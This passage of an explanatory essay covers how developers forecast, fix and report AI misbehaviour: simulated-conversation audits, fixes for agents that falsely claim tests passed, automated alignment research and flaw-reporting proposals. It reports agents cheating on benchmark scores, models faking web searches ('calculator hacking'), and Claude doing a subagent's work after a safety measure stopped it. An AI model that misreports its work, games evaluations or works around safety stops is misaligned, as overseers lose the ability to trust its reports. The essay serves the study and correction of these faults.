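Developers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the unreleased model write the next response. An automatic audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders measure how often each known kind occurs to forecast its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same graders measure the rates in real use, which shows how accurate the forecasts were. One study using this method drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August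 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about the use of tools.

The simulation was fairly good at predicting large changes. OpenAI's usual comparison is a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. But for GPT-5.4, many rates barely changed, and the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change.

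The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a fault rather like the false test claims. The model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation software and the software that served real users. They estimate that if the two had matched, the largest error in any forecast would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

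They also report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, and they ran the audit afterwards.

Test awareness was much less of a problem with simulated conversations than with conventional tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of sessions from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

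These are OpenAI's own figures, from conversations that outsiders can't see. The forecast could also match the later measurement even if the grader were wrong, for example if it missed half of all false claims both before and after the release. The main study left out Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and servers that have since changed. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. The model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Its imitations fooled a detector 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Realistic tool responses matter for the false test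 claims because if the simulation returned a clean test run where the real command had failed to start, it would remove the situation that causes the fault.

Outsiders can use the method with public data, though less accurately. Using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the researchers predicted with 63.9% accuracy which of two models would misbehave more often. Even OpenAI's sample is much too small for faults that occur once in ten million conversations.

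### Comparing the possible fixes

| Fix | How soon it helps | What it reaches | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Within hours | One product | The model follows it where it doesn't fit |
| Harness change | Within hours or days | One product | It interferes with correct work |
| Rollback | About a day | Everyone using the new version | It removes the improvements too |
| Data filtering | After the next training run | Later models | It removes useful examples |
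| Changed reward | After the next training run | Later models | It encourages a different bad habit |
| Extra training on new examples | After training and testing | That model and its successors, if the training is repeated | It changes unrelated behaviour |

The quickest fix for the false test claims is to add a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent not to say that tests passed unless it ran them. But even a sensible instruction can do harm, as Anthropic's length limit did. Thariq Shihipar, who also works on Claude Code, told Willison that "do not do this" instructions affect Claude strongly and can confuse it if they conflict with what the user asks for later.

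A harness can check the log instead of relying on the model. It could add a line to the agent's final message stating when the tests last ran and whether they passed. The model might still make the false claim, but the user would see the correct information beside it. A harness can also give the model facts it would otherwise get wrong. For example, Anthropic (2026) changed the results of one of Claude's searches to state that the search covers only part of a directory.

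Rolling back helps only if the older version lacks the fault, which is another reason to test older models. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o because the flattery had increased sharply with one update. If false test claims had increased gradually over several versions, developers might have no acceptable version to restore.

The remaining fixes change the weights. Suppose an agent falsely reports success because the reward model is given only the agent's final message and scores reports of success highly. Filtering false claims out of the example responses would help a little, but reinforcement learning would encourage them again. It would be better to give the reward model the log as well. A developer who didn't know the cause could easily choose the wrong fix.

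Developers often combine a quick fix in the prompt with a slower one in training, as OpenAI did when it told Codex not to mention goblins and removed the reward from the training of later models. They then need to test the later model without the prompt instruction, because the instruction could hide a failed training fix. The same test can show when an instruction is no longer needed. Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newest models, while older models keep the full version.

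### Removing the phrase but not the habit

A developer who trains the agent not to write "all tests pass" may end up with one that writes "I've verified that everything works". To notice this, the developer has to set aside some cases and not use them while working on the fix. These held-out cases should include different wording and different claims of the same kind, such as saying that it has read a document it never opened. Here are some invented results for two possible fixes:

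| How often the agent gets it wrong | Before | After fix A | After fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases used to develop the fix | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| Held-out cases with other wording | 30% | 27% | 6% |
| Held-out cases with other false claims | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| Near misses | 2% | 14% | 3% |

Fix B has reduced the habit itself. Fix A has mostly removed a phrase, and the agent now often fails to report tests that passed. Fix A looks better if judged only by the cases used to develop it.

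Held-out cases become less useful the more developers use them to choose between fixes. If a developer tries 50 fixes, the one with the best held-out score may have scored well partly by luck. The developer then needs new cases, and recent user reports are a good source.

### Can AI agents find the fix?

With a good eval, developers can leave much of the search for a fix to AI agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten faults: sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deception, hallucination, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting flawed rewards and concealing uncertainty.

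For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions or on answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's scores and code.

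On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing only the easiest version of a fault. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

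For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved on the original model in a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always to simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault. When agents had only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. Even a significant improvement can be partial. In two later runs on sycophancy, the full set of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

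Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could each spend up to eight hours on an idea. For all seven faults these ideas covered, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was far from equal. The humans each submitted a written idea and never saw a result, while the agents could try again after every failure. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. A researcher who had seen those results could have reduced the amount of training and tried again. The experiment shows that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour, but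 it doesn't show that they have better ideas than humans.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its data, so the 65% score may overstate the improvement.

The researchers caught 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 methods. In most of them, agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Ten of the 39 involved training data that imitated a benchmark. Monitoring found no cheating in the methods reported as best.

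The agents could work only because somebody had already built good benchmarks. The researchers suggest automating the building of benchmarks too, with software that turns a few examples of a new fault into a realistic eval. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. An eval that defines the behaviour badly could lead to such errors, because the agents would make hundreds of attempts to improve the wrong behaviour.

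The agents also never had to find out why a model misbehaved. Their training counteracts the fault but leaves its cause in place. If a reward taught a model to make false claims about tests and the developer keeps using that reward, the next model may learn to make them again. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### What reporters hear back

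Someone who files a report on a public tracker can usually see whether it is open or closed. A closed report may mean that the developer fixed the fault, or only that a bot closed it for lack of recent activity.

Change logs contain more detail, but users can rarely tell from them what happened to a particular complaint. According to one entry in Claude Code's log, when a safety measure stops a subagent, Anthropic now instructs Claude to retry with a narrower request or tell the user, instead of doing the work itself. The entry doesn't record who reported the old behaviour, how common it was or whether the new wording works. Another entry records that Anthropic withdrew an earlier fix, which had preserved Claude's reasoning when users resumed old conversations, but gives no reason. The entry for a new default model, Claude Fable 5.2, gives its context length and price but nothing about its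 behaviour.

The postmortems on Claude Code and the goblins were far more informative, but developers tend to publish postmortems only after a fault has attracted wide attention. Individuals sometimes get a proper answer. For example, OpenAI thanked johnzfitch in its release notes for tracing a slowdown.

Paid reporting programmes exclude most complaints about behaviour. OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, and to qualify, the hijacking of an agent must be reproducible at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). A similar rule would exclude a false claim about tests if it occurred in 30% of runs, even in a minimal reproduction. The programme also requires a risk of real harm. OpenAI says it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse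 with a new bug bounty*.

Many companies offer less than this. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 39% of the vendors it examined either dismissed reports about AI or gave people no way to submit them.

### A standard form for AI flaws

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 researchers for a common system for reporting flaws in AI models. A standard report would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, it should also include how often they occur. "False claims in 11 of 40 runs of the attached project" would give a developer much more information than "it lies about tests".

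Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* describes a proposal in which a central organisation would pass each report to every company affected, since similar models often have the same flaws, and publish it after a delay. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. The proposal also includes tracking whether and how developers deal with the flaws.

Some of the same people later built a reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first surveyed 12 existing systems, whose forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Developers said they need to know the model's version and the product through which the person used it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total,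 and produces a report that software can read and send to several organisations.

There are reasonable objections to publishing more. The evidence for a false test claim is a session log, which may contain a company's private code. A full explanation of the cause could reveal how a developer designs its rewards. If a developer publishes its test cases, others can train models to pass them, as some of the cheating agents tried to do with benchmarks. Longpre and colleagues add that attackers could exploit a collection of unfixed flaws.

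These objections apply mostly to the logs, the test cases and flaws that attackers could use. A developer could keep those private and still publish the definition of the fault, the number of sessions tested, and how often the fault occurred before and after the fix. For example, OpenAI's study of simulated conversations reports only aggregate rates. Transluce, an independent evaluator, usually gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats behavioural flaws separately.

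A simpler form could also bring in too many reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how people using AI tools have flooded software projects with weak or duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called his project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". GitHub now requires a working demonstration with each security report. Duplicate reports of behavioural faults are somewhat useful because they suggest how widespread a problem is, but somebody still has to read them or build software that groups them reliably.

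By the second half of 2026, companies and researchers had adopted only parts of the proposal. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that companies whose bug bounties HackerOne runs can now choose to adopt its standard legal protections for people who test their AI systems. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* describes a US bill that would have NIST, a federal standards agency, set rules for reporting flaws and maintain a central database.

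FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when its creators released it on 1 July. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. By default it keeps no copy of a report, so it can't by itself track whether a developer fixes the flaw. Its creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.
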